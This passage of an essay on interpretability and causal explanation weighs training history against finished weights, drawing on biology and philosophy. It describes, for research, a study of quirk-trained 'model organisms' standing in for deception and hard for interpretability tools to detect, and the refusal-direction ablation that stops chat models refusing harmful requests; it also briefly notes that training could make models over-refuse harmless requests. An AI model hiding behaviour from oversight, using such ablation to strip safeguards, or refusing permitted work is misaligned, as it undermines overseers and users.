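The heads behind the sudden improvement may have formed gradually. In controlled settings, Singh and colleagues (2024) found that many heads developed gradually and that their contributions were largely additive, even though the overall change was abrupt. Researchers who looked only for a component that changed abruptly when performance improved could therefore have missed the heads responsible.

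Later training complicates matters further. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found that some induction heads turn into "function vector" heads, which come to dominate when a model learns a task from a few examples in its prompt. *Position* adds that models rely less on induction heads for a task as they memorise it in their weights. In experiments on artificial sequences, Singh and colleagues (2023) found that the ability to learn from context could disappear while training error was still falling. So the history of induction heads may correctly explain how a model first learned to use context but be a poor guide to how the finished model does it.

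Research on training data shows more clearly how training can be part of the explanation. Chan and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on artificial sequences and found that they learned from context only when items recurred in bursts and the data included many rare classes. When the same content was spread evenly, the networks stored the answers in their weights instead. The pattern of a network's training data is therefore a large part of why it uses its context rather than answers stored in its weights.

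But studying the finished network often has to come first. Some small networks trained to do modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, memorise their training examples long before they can solve new problems. Nanda and colleagues (2023) worked out the trigonometric method one such network learned, then measured how far that method had developed at earlier checkpoints. It had developed gradually while the network still did little better than chance on new problems. The team could recognise the early stages only because they already knew the finished mechanism.

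### When a readable representation does nothing

Researchers often use probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tracked both the presence and the use of information through training in six models from the Pythia family, which has publicly available checkpoints. The models had between 160 million and 12 billion parameters, and Xun tested each at eight checkpoints on four families of simple tasks.

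By step 1,000, the earliest checkpoint, probes could read the target information almost perfectly in every model, scoring at least 0.990 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models' own answers contained much less of this information. In the largest model, their score rose from 0.524 to 0.909 over training. To test whether the readable information affected the answers, Xun pushed the activations along the direction the probe found and compared the result with pushes in random directions. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, this had no detectable effect. In four others, all within the first 2,000 steps, it made the answers worse. It improved them only in the largest model at step 8,000, and that effect was gone by step 16,000.

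Xun, the paper's only author, presents this as information becoming readable before it becomes causal, but in most of these models it never became detectably causal. We should also be cautious about the exceptions, since about two of 48 results would pass the same threshold by chance. The method wasn't very sensitive, and in the two largest models its noise was greater than the biggest effect anywhere in the study. A replication on two OLMo-2 models gave weaker results in the same direction.

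The results support Saphra's suspicion of explanations based on what researchers can observe inside a network. But the last checkpoint alone would have shown that a readable direction can have no detectable effect. The earlier checkpoints show that information can be readable before a model is any good at the task, so being able to read it is weak evidence that the model uses it. *Position* describes an even simpler check, applying a method to a network whose weights are still random. Sparse autoencoders and saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly matter most, can both produce plausible interpretations of such networks. If an interpretation looks just as good before training, it isn't enough on its own to show what the network has learned.

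Timing is more useful when combined with interventions. Trott and Rivière studied how Pythia models learn to separate the meanings of ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". The ability began to appear around step 1,000. At the same time, two of the four attention heads in one layer of the smallest model began to attend more from "lamb" to words like "marinated". Trott and Rivière then ablated the relevant heads at every checkpoint. This hurt performance more than ablating random heads, but had no effect before the models had the ability. In larger models the effect was partial, because several heads had similar functions.

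This study uses training as evidence for a claim about what particular heads do. Trott thinks any scientific understanding of a model should draw on its causal history, but he treats that history as one of many connected pieces of evidence. He doubts that any single procedure will settle how language models work, and wants researchers to state what they are trying to explain.

### The same behaviour from different training

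Training also seems to matter in *The Model Organism Lottery*, where models differed internally even when they showed the same quirk equally strongly. Researchers trained 61 models of about 1 billion parameters, each to have one of three harmless quirks as a stand-in for behaviours such as deception. The quirks were believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military.

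They used seven training methods. Three fine-tuned an existing model, one on example conversations, one on documents that conveyed the quirk indirectly, and one on pairs of better and worse answers. Another three did the same with unrelated text mixed in. The seventh added the quirk to the preference data used in the model's original post-training, which is closer to how an unwanted behaviour might arise in practice. The team adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk would show it at similar rates, and nearly all came within 6 percentage points of the model trained by the seventh method.

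The team then looked for the quirks with several interpretability techniques, including activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Quirks from the seventh method were usually among the hardest to find. The team also trained "student" models on the outputs of models that already had a quirk. Activation oracles identified the quirk in 16.3 per cent of tests on the students, compared with 41.1 per cent on the original models. Changing only the order of the training examples made little difference, though the team tested this only on the cake-baking quirk.

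These differences don't show that an explanation of a model's behaviour has to mention the model's training. Whatever makes a quirk hard to find is present in the finished weights, so an exact copy of the model would be just as hard to interpret, however it was produced. The study doesn't identify the internal difference, although the authors suggest that the unnatural style of some fine-tuning data may leave traces that make a quirk easier to find.

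Training history is still valuable evidence. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model to lie and finds that an interpretability method works well on it. That success may mean little for a model that learned to lie during ordinary post-training, and the company can only see this problem if it knows how the two models' training differed.

### The same algorithm in changing heads

Some of the best evidence in favour of studying finished models comes from research on training. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracked circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. It covered four simple tasks, one of which is to continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

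The trained models solve this task in three steps. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. Others use this to steer attention away from "John". Finally, "name-mover" heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output, while "copy suppression" heads make "John" less likely.

The team found that individual heads gained and lost functions during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 in layer 4 became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. A head that helped the model continue sequences such as dates lost this function near the end of training, just as another head gained it. The models' performance stayed steady through such changes.

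To test whether the algorithm had also changed, the team measured how much each step depended on the heads thought to carry it out. They repeated this at many checkpoints after the circuit formed, in models from 160 million parameters upwards. The scores were generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the name-mover and copy suppression heads. None of the models showed a dramatic shift in its algorithm when individual heads changed roles. Larger models used the same algorithm with small differences.

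This counts against the idea that a finished model is usually a misleading place to start, because someone who had studied only the last checkpoint would have found an algorithm that had been in place for most of training. However, Tigges and colleagues tested the algorithm's stability on only one task and in one family of models, and they think it quite possible that harder tasks, which allow a wider range of solutions, would give different results.

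The checkpoints also show how detailed an explanation can be before it stops applying to other stages of training. "Head 6 in layer 4 copies the name" was true for only part of the run, whereas "Some heads copy the name that appeared once" was true from the formation of the circuit to the end. In terms of causal abstraction, the more durable explanation has a single variable for name-moving, which different heads can carry out at different times. *Position* similarly concludes that a description naming a specific neuron may capture a detail of one implementation instead of a stable mechanism. Here, too, training provides evidence about which description will last, but the description itself mentions only the network's computation.

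Models of very different sizes learned these tasks after similar amounts of text. Tigges and colleagues suggest that this may be because the models all trained on the same data, in which the relevant patterns are equally common. We can discover that the finished models use similar algorithms by comparing them, but to explain why they do, we would probably have to look at the training they had in common.

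## The view that the question asked decides which causes belong

A researcher who explains a network's behaviour from its finished weights and one who insists on including training may be answering different questions. Pluralists about explanation think this happens often. They hold that every event has many causes, and that which ones to cite depends on the question. Biologists developed versions of this view long before anyone applied it to neural networks, because animals also have both an internal mechanism and a long history.

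### Why the warbler flew south

Mayr (1961), an evolutionary biologist, asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire started flying south on the night of 25 August. He gave four causes and considered them equally legitimate. A cold air mass passed over that day. The bird was already ready to migrate, because its body responds to shortening days. It had inherited genes that made it respond to such signals. Warblers eat insects, so it would have starved if it had stayed for the winter.

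Mayr called the weather and the bird's physiological state proximate causes. He called the genetic constitution and the lack of winter food ultimate causes, because they have a history and became part of the species through natural selection. Functional biologists study proximate causes to learn how an organism works, while evolutionary biologists study ultimate causes to learn how it came to be that way. Mayr thought a complete understanding needs both, and that biologists could have avoided many heated arguments by noticing that one side meant proximate causes and the other ultimate ones. For example, early writers explained the growth of a tadpole's legs as an adaptation to life on land. Jacques Loeb objected that even the youngest tadpole, which can't live on land, grows legs if it eats thyroid gland. Both could be right, since Loeb was describing what makes legs grow in a particular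 tadpole, not why frogs evolved to have them.

In the bleach refusal, the word "ammonia" loosely corresponds to the cold air, the activations to the bird's physiological state, the weights to its genes, and training to natural selection. Mayr's "ultimate" doesn't mean "distal", because the warbler's genes are at work in its cells on the night it leaves. The weights are also a proximate cause in any graph that includes them, and only the training behind them is distal. Natural selection works on populations over many generations, whereas training repeatedly adjusts one set of weights, which is more like an animal learning.

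Nikolaas Tinbergen, who studied animal behaviour, distinguished four questions about a behaviour in his 1963 essay *On Aims and Methods of Ethology*: what mechanism produces it, how it develops in the individual (including through learning), how it helps the animal survive and reproduce, and how it evolved. Biologists usually count mechanism and development as proximate, and function and evolution as ultimate.

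For refusal, the mechanism is the path from the prompt to the output, and development is the training of that model. Evolution might be a model's descent from earlier ones, as when Qwen2's pretraining data included text from Qwen 1.5. Function is the hardest to translate, since a network doesn't reproduce. It could mean what the developers wanted refusals for, or what refusals contributed to the model's score in training, and these can differ. If the scoring favoured refusal too strongly, a model could learn to refuse harmless requests that its developers wanted it to answer.

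Training therefore fits Tinbergen's question about development, which biologists class as proximate, but it also plays the role that natural selection plays in animals, which they class as ultimate. *Position* calls it the "ultimate cause", but someone using a different analogy could fairly call it proximate, so we can't use these labels to decide whether an explanation should include training. We can still follow biologists in separating the questions before arguing about the answers.

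### Triggering and structuring causes

The philosopher Fred Dretske drew a similar distinction that doesn't depend on evolution. One example in his book *Explaining Behavior* (1988) is a thermostat that turns on a furnace when a room gets cold. The drop in temperature is the triggering cause, which explains why the furnace came on at that moment. The structuring cause explains why a drop in temperature turns on the furnace instead of opening the garage door. It could be the wiring between the thermostat and the furnace, or the electrician who installed it.

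*Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior* (Dretske, 2004) defines structuring causes as events that cause a triggering cause to produce its effect. Moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are structuring causes. Dretske used the distinction to argue that facts about representation can be structuring causes of behaviour, even though biological events trigger it.

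To apply this to a network, suppose that a base model, which has only been through pretraining, and a chat model made from it refuse two requests with these invented probabilities:

| | Advertisement for bleach | Advertisement for bleach and ammonia |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 10% |
| Chat model | 2% | 97% |

In the chat model, adding ammonia to the request raises the probability of a refusal by 95 percentage points, so the word is a strong trigger. In the base model, it raises the probability by only 8 points. Fine-tuning is a structuring cause because it accounts for this difference. Fine-tuning does not change the probability of a refusal when the request mentions bleach alone.

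Dretske counted as structuring causes both the conditions that enable a trigger to have its effect and whatever earlier event brought those conditions about. For the chat model, these are the weights and the fine-tuning, respectively. Someone who accepts his distinction can therefore end an explanation at the weights or trace it back to training.

The distinction between triggers and structures also differs from the distinction between the prompt and the weights, because a prompt can contain both triggers and structures. Many companies start every conversation with standing instructions, such as "Never discuss household chemicals." These change how the model responds to the word "bleach" later on, much as rewiring the thermostat would change what happens when the room gets cold.

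### Rather than what?

The alternative built into a question is its contrast, and stating it makes it clearer which question somebody is asking. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) repeat a well-known example in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*: "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean "Why did Adam eat it, and not someone else?" or "Why did he eat the apple, and not something else?"

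Mayr's warbler shows how the contrast in a question determines which causes answer it. A screech owl nested next to the warbler but didn't migrate. The cold air passed over both birds, so it can't explain why the warbler left and the owl stayed, but the difference in their genes can. The weather better explains why the warbler left on 25 August rather than the night before, because its genes were the same on both nights. The philosopher Peter Lipton stated a general condition in *Contrastive Explanation* (1990). To explain why one thing happened rather than another, we should cite a cause of the first that has no counterpart in the history of the second.

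We can ask at least three contrastive questions about the bleach refusal:

- Why did the model refuse this request rather than the one about bleach alone? The weights and the whole of training are the same in both cases, so the answer must be something that differs between the prompts or between the activations they produce, such as the "harmful request" features.
- Why does the chat model refuse when its base model does not? The prompt and the pretraining are now the same, and the answer is the fine-tuning.
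- Why does this model refuse when another, with the same fine-tuning, does not? If the other model's developers had removed every page about poisonous gases from its pretraining data, the answer would be the pretraining.

So pretraining is a background condition for the first two questions but a difference-maker for the third, although it is equally far back in all three. The contrast in a question can also be false. Some base models refuse some requests, so before asking why a chat model refuses a request when its base model doesn't, we should check how the base model responds. If it also refuses, but less often, we can ask about the difference in frequency instead.

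### A direction for refusal

Arditi and colleagues (2024) built the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts into an experiment, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran chat models on a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, then averaged the residual stream activations over each set and subtracted:

$r = \mu_{harmful} - \mu_{harmless}$

Anything the two sets have in common, such as the format of a conversation, should largely cancel out. The result $r$ is a direction in the space of activations. To ablate it, the team removed from each activation $x$ whatever lay along that direction:

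$x' = x - (\hat{r} \cdot x)\hat{r}$

where $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length 1. Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers, with $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $x = (5, 5)$. The amount of $x$ along $\hat{r}$ is $3 + 4 = 7$. Subtracting 7 times $\hat{r}$, which is $(4.2, 5.6)$, leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$, and none of this lies along $\hat{r}$.

The team tested 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, and found such a direction in each. Ablating it stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions, with little effect on their other abilities, and adding it made them refuse harmless instructions. This is strong evidence about why a chat model refuses one prompt and not another. But the team intervened only on finished models, so the results can't show which training stage gave the direction its effect.

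Later studies found that refusal is more complicated. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by optimisation instead of averaging, and found several that affect refusal independently. Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated harmfulness from refusal. Pushing activations along a harmfulness direction led models to treat harmless requests as harmful, whereas pushing them along a refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing whether models treated the request as harmful. Comparing harmful and harmless prompts can confuse harmfulness with refusal, because models usually refuse the harmful ones. Comparing harmful prompts that a model refuses with harmful prompts that it answers would isolate refusal better.

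*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* also reports that steering along any of the directions it identifies has nearly the same effect on how often a model refuses. The choice of direction mainly affects how the model refuses. A single direction may therefore be enough to explain why a model refused rather than complied, but not why it cited a lack of information rather than a danger.

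### Choosing a cause for the listener

A contrast excludes causes shared by both cases, but several usually remain. Harding and colleagues think a speaker should cite the one most useful to the listener. They measure an explanation's quality by how much it improves the listener's decisions compared with no explanation.

In their main example, a house with a thatched roof catches fire during a drought. Bob, who lives nearby, asks why. He knows about the roof and the drought, but not whether either can cause a fire. Suppose the fire needed both. If Bob is wondering whether to replace his own thatched roof, the better answer mentions the roof. Hearing that the drought was a cause would teach him just as much about the fire, but it wouldn't help him decide.

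Often the speaker doesn't know what the listener has to decide. Harding and colleagues then imagine the listener playing a game in which he picks one variable to change. His score is the probability that changing it would change whether there is a fire, taken over all the situations that might arise. Suppose there is a drought 80 per cent of the time, and 10 per cent of houses have thatched roofs:

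| | Changing the roof matters | Changing the drought matters |
|---|---|---|
| Fire needs both | 80% (when there is a drought) | 10% (when the roof is thatch) |
| Either is enough | 20% (when there is no drought) | 90% (when the roof is not thatch) |

If a fire needs both the drought and the roof, the speaker should cite the roof, the less usual cause. If either alone is enough, the speaker should cite the drought, the more usual one. Harding and colleagues point to a growing body of experiments in which people choose causes this way.

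The same reasoning could explain why people rarely mention pretraining. If Lindsey and colleagues are right, the bleach refusal needed both pretraining and fine-tuning. Nearly all language models were pretrained on text that mentions poisonous gases, but fewer have had refusal training, so a speaker should usually cite the refusal training. On this account, speakers should leave out pretraining because it is so common, not because it came earlier. If most developers started removing text that mentions these gases, a model trained on it would be unusual, and its pretraining might become the better cause to cite.

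An explanation can be useful even if it names a cause the listener already knows. In another of the paper's examples, Bob arrives late to meet Alice and Charlie, and can see that Charlie is cross. He knows that his lateness is one reason, but wonders whether Charlie is also upset about a forgotten birthday. If Alice has time to name only one cause and says "because you were late", Bob can infer that the birthday wasn't a cause, since she would otherwise have mentioned it. Similarly, an engineer who blames a refusal on fine-tuning might be telling a colleague that the new keyword filter didn't contribute.

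Harding and colleagues also criticise one of the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's three criteria for choosing between explanations, which resembles the argument from screening off. Under this criterion, an explanation is better if it screens off its rival and its rival doesn't screen it off. They object that this would always require us to prefer later links in a causal chain, and they cite some experiments in which people preferred earlier ones. This casts doubt on the claim, made in psychological work cited by Saphra and Wiegreffe, that people generally explain things by the nearest mechanism.

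The account is harder to apply to interpretability than to house fires. In the paper's examples, the speaker knows the whole causal situation, and the listener knows which variables exist but not how they are related. An interpretability researcher rarely knows the whole situation, and often has to introduce variables that nobody had thought of, such as a "harmful request" feature. Harding and colleagues acknowledge that explanations are often most useful when they introduce new variables, but leave such explanations to future work.

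### Peacocks and peahens

Mayr's division between proximate and ultimate causes has critics within biology. Fifty years after his article, Laland, Sterelny and colleagues argued in *Cause and effect in biology revisited* that the division may now be hindering the field. Their concern is reciprocal causation, in which the products of evolution go on to influence evolution. Peacocks have long tails because peahens in earlier generations preferred them, but those preferences also evolved, partly because of the tails that males already had. A peahen's choice of mate is a proximate cause when we explain one mating, and part of the ultimate explanation when we explain the tail.

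Mayr sometimes made the division very strict. In 1980 he wrote that we learn nothing about how natural selection built a genetic program by discovering how that program produces an animal's traits. Critics reply that how animals develop can steer evolution, for example by making some new traits more likely to appear than others. Biologists who side with Mayr think this reply confuses mechanistic explanations with evolutionary ones.

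The objection is convincing against the idea that biologists can sort causes permanently into two kinds. It is weaker against pluralism, because a pluralist can say that the peahen's choice belongs in both explanations. The feedback isn't circular once we separate the generations, because preferences in one generation affect tails in the next, which affect preferences after that. A language model's outputs can also end up in the training data of later models, and we could separate those models in the same way.

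### Is the answer a matter of taste?

If explanations depend on what somebody wants to know, it may seem that anything could explain anything. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon raised this objection against van Fraassen in 1987. Van Fraassen required an explanation to be relevant to the question but didn't restrict what could count as relevant, so a strange enough standard of relevance would allow any fact to explain any other.

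Harding and colleagues avoid this by requiring that an explanation cite an actual cause. They discuss Salmon's example of a man who takes birth control pills and doesn't become pregnant. The pills don't explain this, however interested the listener is in them, because he wouldn't have become pregnant without them. They treat an old example of a fatal carriage accident the same way. A physician blames a haemorrhage, a barrister the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder the brakes and a town planner the tall shrubs at the turning. All four cite parts of the same causal model, as do the five people who explain the bleach refusal. Harding and colleagues add that the audience matters more than the speaker's job. If the physician saw the crash and has to testify about whether the driver was distracted, the victim's internal injuries are irrelevant.

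Once we have fixed the contrast, the answer is a matter of fact. If someone claims that a model refused because the request began with a capital letter, we can test the claim by changing the letter and running the prompt again. The listener's interests affect which causes are worth mentioning, but they don't determine whether the capital letter was a cause.

People can still choose a contrast for bad reasons. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice and a regulator asks why. The company could truthfully reply that the user phrased the question unusually, which explains why the chatbot gave that advice to this user and not to others. But the regulator probably wants to know why this chatbot gave the advice when a competitor's would not have. Pluralism can show that the company has answered a different question, but not which question the regulator ought to care about.

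Even a carefully chosen contrast may not settle the dispute about training. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also treat a scientific explanation as an answer to a why-question, and one of their examples is why a network generalises the way it does. Someone asking this could want to know which algorithm the network has learned, or why training produced that algorithm rather than another that fits the training data equally well.

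The comparison between a chat model and its base model has the same ambiguity. Only the chat model has been fine-tuned, but the two models also differ in their weights and in their activations on the harmful prompt. Someone who wants explanations to stop at the trained model could say that the chat model refuses because its weights connect harm to refusal, while the base model's weights do not. This answers the question correctly without mentioning training. We need to mention training only if we also want to know why the weights differ.

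## How to tell a cause from a background condition

Contrasting two cases excludes every cause they share, but researchers still need ways to find and compare the causes that remain. An older doubt is that the distinction between causes and background conditions may reflect only our interests. In *A System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill considered a man who eats a certain dish and dies. People would blame the dish, although the man might have lived if he had been healthier or the weather had been different. Mill thought the real cause is the whole set of conditions, and that we have no scientific basis for picking out one of them.

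Franklin-Hall (2015), in *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy*, reports that most philosophers since Mill have accepted only a pragmatic distinction between causes and background conditions, one that depends on the interests of whoever is asking. Some hold that every condition is equally a cause, a view that Beebee calls egalitarianism. Our habit of citing only some conditions as causes challenges this view, because it suggests that we don't regard all of them as genuine causes.

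Germund Hesslow's 1988 essay *The Problem of Causal Selection* gave our interests a more definite role in selecting causes. He argued that when we explain something, we compare it with other things and select the condition that accounts for the difference. That condition is genes when we compare Mayr's warbler with the owl, and the weather when we compare the warbler with itself a night earlier.

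### One attention head, two factors

We can apply the same idea to a network. Suppose a language model reads "The shop is open. Can I go in?" and must answer "Yes" or "No". A transformer gives each possible token a score, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Let $L$ be the logit for "Yes" minus the logit for "No". "Yes" is about 20 times as likely as "No" when $L$ is 3, equally likely when $L$ is 0, and about a twentieth as likely when $L$ is −3.

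Suppose also that a single attention head settles the answer, so that

$L = g × s$

Here $g$ measures how strongly the head attends to the word that describes the shop, and $s$ measures what the head copies from that word. The word "open" makes $s$ positive and "closed" makes it negative. We can try four prompts, two of which have 105 words about the shop's history between the two sentences. The extra text draws away some of the head's attention, which lowers $g$.

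| Prompt | $g$ | $s$ | $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: open, short | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| B: closed, short | 2 | −1.5 | −3 |
| C: open, long | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| D: closed, long | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.75 |

If we set $g$ to zero on prompt A or B, $L$ becomes 0 and the model favours neither "Yes" nor "No" on whether the shop is open, so the behaviour depends on $g$. But swapping the values of $g$ between A and B changes nothing, because both are 2. Swapping $s$ instead changes $L$ from 3 to −3 on one prompt and from −3 to 3 on the other. So if we want to know why the model favours "Yes" on A but "No" on B, $g$ is a background condition and $s$ is the difference-maker.

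The model is less sure on C than on A, with "Yes" only about twice as likely as "No" on C. For this difference, the roles reverse, so $g$ is the cause and $s$ is a background condition. Swapping $s$ between A and C changes nothing, whereas giving A the lower value of $g$ reduces $L$ from 3 to 0.75.

### Causes that actually vary

Waters (2007), in *Causes that Make a Difference*, tried to show that Mill's question has an objective answer. Biologists often single out genes as causes and treat the rest of the cell as background, although an organism needs both. Waters thought they could justify this by looking at what actually varies. In one of his examples, many things could have changed the eye colour of some laboratory fruit flies, but only one gene varied among the flies, and that variation fully accounted for the differences in colour.

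Waters called such a gene "the actual difference maker". Weber (2017), in *Causal Selection vs Causal Parity in Biology*, sets out the definition. A variable $X$ is the actual difference maker for $Y$ in a population if:

- $X$ causes $Y$;
- $Y$ actually varies in the population;
- the causal relationship holds across the values that other variables actually take there;
- the variation in $X$ fully accounts for the variation in $Y$.

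"Fully accounts" means that individuals with the same $X$ have the same $Y$, and that giving everyone the same $X$ would remove the differences in $Y$. It also means that changing any other variable to another value it already takes in the population would not change $Y$. If $X$ accounts for only part of the variation, it is *an* actual difference maker.

In a population of prompts A and B, $s$ is the actual difference maker, and in a population of A and C, $g$ is. With all four prompts, both are actual difference makers, so neither is the only one, and we can't always say how much of a difference in $L$ is due to each. For example, $L$ is 3 for A and −0.75 for D. Giving A the value of $g$ from D lowers $L$ by 2.25, and giving it the value of $s$ from D lowers $L$ by 6, but making both changes lowers it by only 3.75. Because $g$ and $s$ multiply, neither accounts for a fixed share of the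 difference.

Causes far from the output can meet the definition as well as causes close to it. The value of $s$ depends on whether the prompt contains "open" or "closed", so changing that word also changes $L$. Once we add the word to the graph, $s$ is therefore no longer *the* actual difference maker for A and B, but the word and $s$ are each *an* actual difference maker. Similarly, if we compare a chat model with its base model, both the fine-tuning and the internal changes it caused can qualify.

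Northcott (2009) objects in *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?* that Waters has not answered Mill's doubt. Waters admits that we choose which population to study, but says that this choice only specifies the effect we want to explain. Northcott replies that it also restricts the causes. The flies' eye colour may depend on a protein as well as the gene, but the protein can't be an actual difference maker if every fly in the chosen population has it. Similarly, a researcher who chooses prompts A and B rules out $g$ before running any experiment.

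Weber raises a different problem. Immature red blood cells make only haemoglobin, so the genes and messenger RNA in those cells are not actual difference makers for which protein they make. Yet it seems natural to describe the genes' role as we would in any other cell. Similarly, if we study only prompt A, nothing varies, so neither $g$ nor $s$ is an actual difference maker. *How Biological Technology Should Inform the Causal Selection Debate* answers a similar objection by arguing that the relevant population can be wider than the sample in the experiment. We could treat prompt A as a sample of all the questions people ask about shops, but we would then have to decide which questions those are.

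Northcott's objection is hard to answer, but our interests don't decide everything. *Causal selection in context (2025)* describes the philosopher Lauren Ross's view that choosing causes has a pragmatic part and an objective part. Scientists set their aims according to their interests, but those aims don't determine which causes have the properties needed to achieve the aims.

### Stability and proportionality

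When several causes vary at once, we may want to know which makes the best explanation. Woodward (2009), in *Causation in Biology*, discusses stability, proportionality and specificity, three properties relevant to this choice.

A causal relationship is stable if it continues to hold when background conditions change. Raising $s$ from −1.5 to 1.5 increases $L$ by 6 on a short prompt and by only 1.5 on a long one, but it favours "Yes" whenever $g$ is positive. Raising $g$ from 0.5 to 2 increases $L$ by 2.25 if the shop is open and decreases it by 2.25 if the shop is closed, so "More attention favours 'Yes'" is unstable. However, a relationship that looks unstable may only need a better description. "More attention makes the model surer of the answer it already favours" is true of all four prompts.

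Proportionality concerns how closely changes in the cause match changes in the effect, and whether the description of the cause includes irrelevant detail. To explain why the model favours "Yes", we only need to say that $s$ is positive. Its exact value of 1.5 is irrelevant, since 1.4 would also have produced "Yes". But to explain why $L$ is exactly 3, we need the exact value of $s$.

Franklin-Hall's 2015 chapter proposes a trade-off between stability and abstraction. Weber summarises her idea as choosing the causes that make the outcome most robust relative to the detail needed to describe them. Saying that the prompt contained the word "open" takes little detail, and the word ensures that the model favours "Yes" on both short and long prompts. Adding that $g$ was 2 takes more detail without making "Yes" any more robust on these prompts, so we can leave it out.

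However, Franklin-Hall (2016) warns in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem* that principles of this kind can lead to explanations so general that they are almost empty. For example, the explanation "Something in the network favoured 'Yes'" matches the answer perfectly and applies to every prompt, but we learn nothing from it. Researchers therefore have to say which variables they are choosing between before they look for the most stable or proportional one.

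### Dials and switches

A cause is more specific when it gives finer control over its effect. *How Biological Technology Should Inform the Causal Selection Debate* gives the example of a refrigerator with an on/off switch and a six-setting dial whose settings each produce a different temperature. Both must be in the right position, but the dial is the more specific cause of the temperature. Ross argues that biologists select causes partly by how much control they provide over the outcome.

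Biologists draw a similar distinction between "instructive" and "permissive" causes. A protein that triggers the growth of an entire body part may only permit that growth, without determining what the part will be like. *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction* (Calcott, 2017) explores whether specificity can clarify this distinction. In our example, $g$ is mostly permissive because it lets information about the shop through, while $s$ is instructive because it determines which answer the model favours.

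Griffiths and colleagues proposed measuring specificity as the mutual information between interventions on a cause and the resulting effect:

$I(do(C); E) = H(E) - H(E | do(C))$

Suppose we set the cause $C$ to a randomly chosen value. $H(E)$ is our uncertainty about the effect $E$ before we know the value, and $H(E | do(C))$ is the average uncertainty that remains once we know it. We measure both in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

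Suppose $g$ is 2 and we set $s$ to −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. $L$ is then −3, −1, 1 or 3. Four equally likely outcomes have 2 bits of uncertainty, and knowing $s$ removes all of it, so $s$ has a specificity of 2 bits. If we instead keep $s$ at 1.5 and switch $g$ between 0 and 2 with equal probability, $L$ is either 0 or 3, so $g$ has a specificity of 1 bit.

These numbers depend on which values we allow and how likely each is. If $g$ can be 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 with equal probability, it produces four different values of $L$ and also has a specificity of 2 bits. If $s$ is 1.5 nine times out of ten and −1.5 otherwise, its specificity falls to about 0.47 bits, and if it is always 1.5, its specificity is zero. Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015) point out in *Measuring Causal Specificity. Supplementary Online Materials* that specificity is not well defined without a probability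 distribution over the cause's values. So anyone who calls one component more specific than another should state which values they considered and how likely each was.

The choice of effect matters too. If we record only whether the model favours "Yes" or "No", the four values of $s$ carry 1 bit about the answer, because the model favours "Yes" for two of them and "No" for the other two. The four positive values of $g$ carry no information, because the model favours "Yes" every time. The measure also doesn't capture the size of an effect. If we choose among our four original prompts at random, $g$ and $s$ each carry 1 bit about $L$, even though swapping $s$ can change $L$ by 6 and swapping $g$ can change it by only 2.25.

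The measure uses interventions because, as the research on probes suggested, a component can hold information that the network doesn't use. Ordinary mutual information would be as high for an inert copy of $s$ as for $s$ itself. Simoes (2024) describes work that applied Griffiths and colleagues' idea to interpretable machine learning, with a measure called "causal information gain" that takes causal structure into account.

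### Which interventions count

Weber argues that a test based on specificity alone would count too many things as causes. When a cell makes a protein, messenger RNA carries the sequence from the gene, and transfer RNA matches each part of that sequence to an amino acid, one of the protein's building blocks. Changing the messenger RNA can produce a huge range of proteins, but so could changing which amino acid each transfer RNA carries. Transfer RNA therefore looks highly specific too, even though biologists usually treat it as part of the machinery that reads the sequence.

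To separate causes from background conditions, Weber suggests that some hypothetical changes are more relevant than others. He borrows an example from Hitchcock and Knobe about a student who fails a test after a night of drinking. She would have avoided the F if she had not been drinking, or if a lion had eaten her teacher, but the second possibility is not worth considering. For biology, Weber considers only "biologically normal" interventions, which are changes that natural processes such as mutation could also produce and that the organism or cell could survive.

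A similar restriction for networks would allow setting a component only to values it takes on real prompts. Setting $g$ to 0.5 would be normal, because a long prompt also brings it to 0.5, but setting it to 100 would not. This would help with Saphra's worry that an intervention can push a network into a state it never encountered in training.

But banning unusual interventions outright would be a mistake. *How Biological Technology Should Inform the Causal Selection Debate* points out that biologists rely on artificial changes in their experiments and explanations, such as engineered transfer RNA from Peter Schultz's laboratory. In interpretability, pushing a feature far beyond its usual range can likewise show what it is able to do. However, this is weaker evidence of what the feature does on an ordinary prompt, so researchers should report how far beyond the usual range they pushed it.

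### Parts that respond to the task

The philosopher Carl Craver suggested another test, called mutual manipulability, in his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*. It is a test for whether something is a working part of a mechanism. The thing must be part of the system, changing it must be able to change the system's behaviour, and changing the behaviour must be able to change it. For example, neuroscientists can damage a brain region to see whether memory suffers, and can also give someone a memory task to see whether the region becomes more active.

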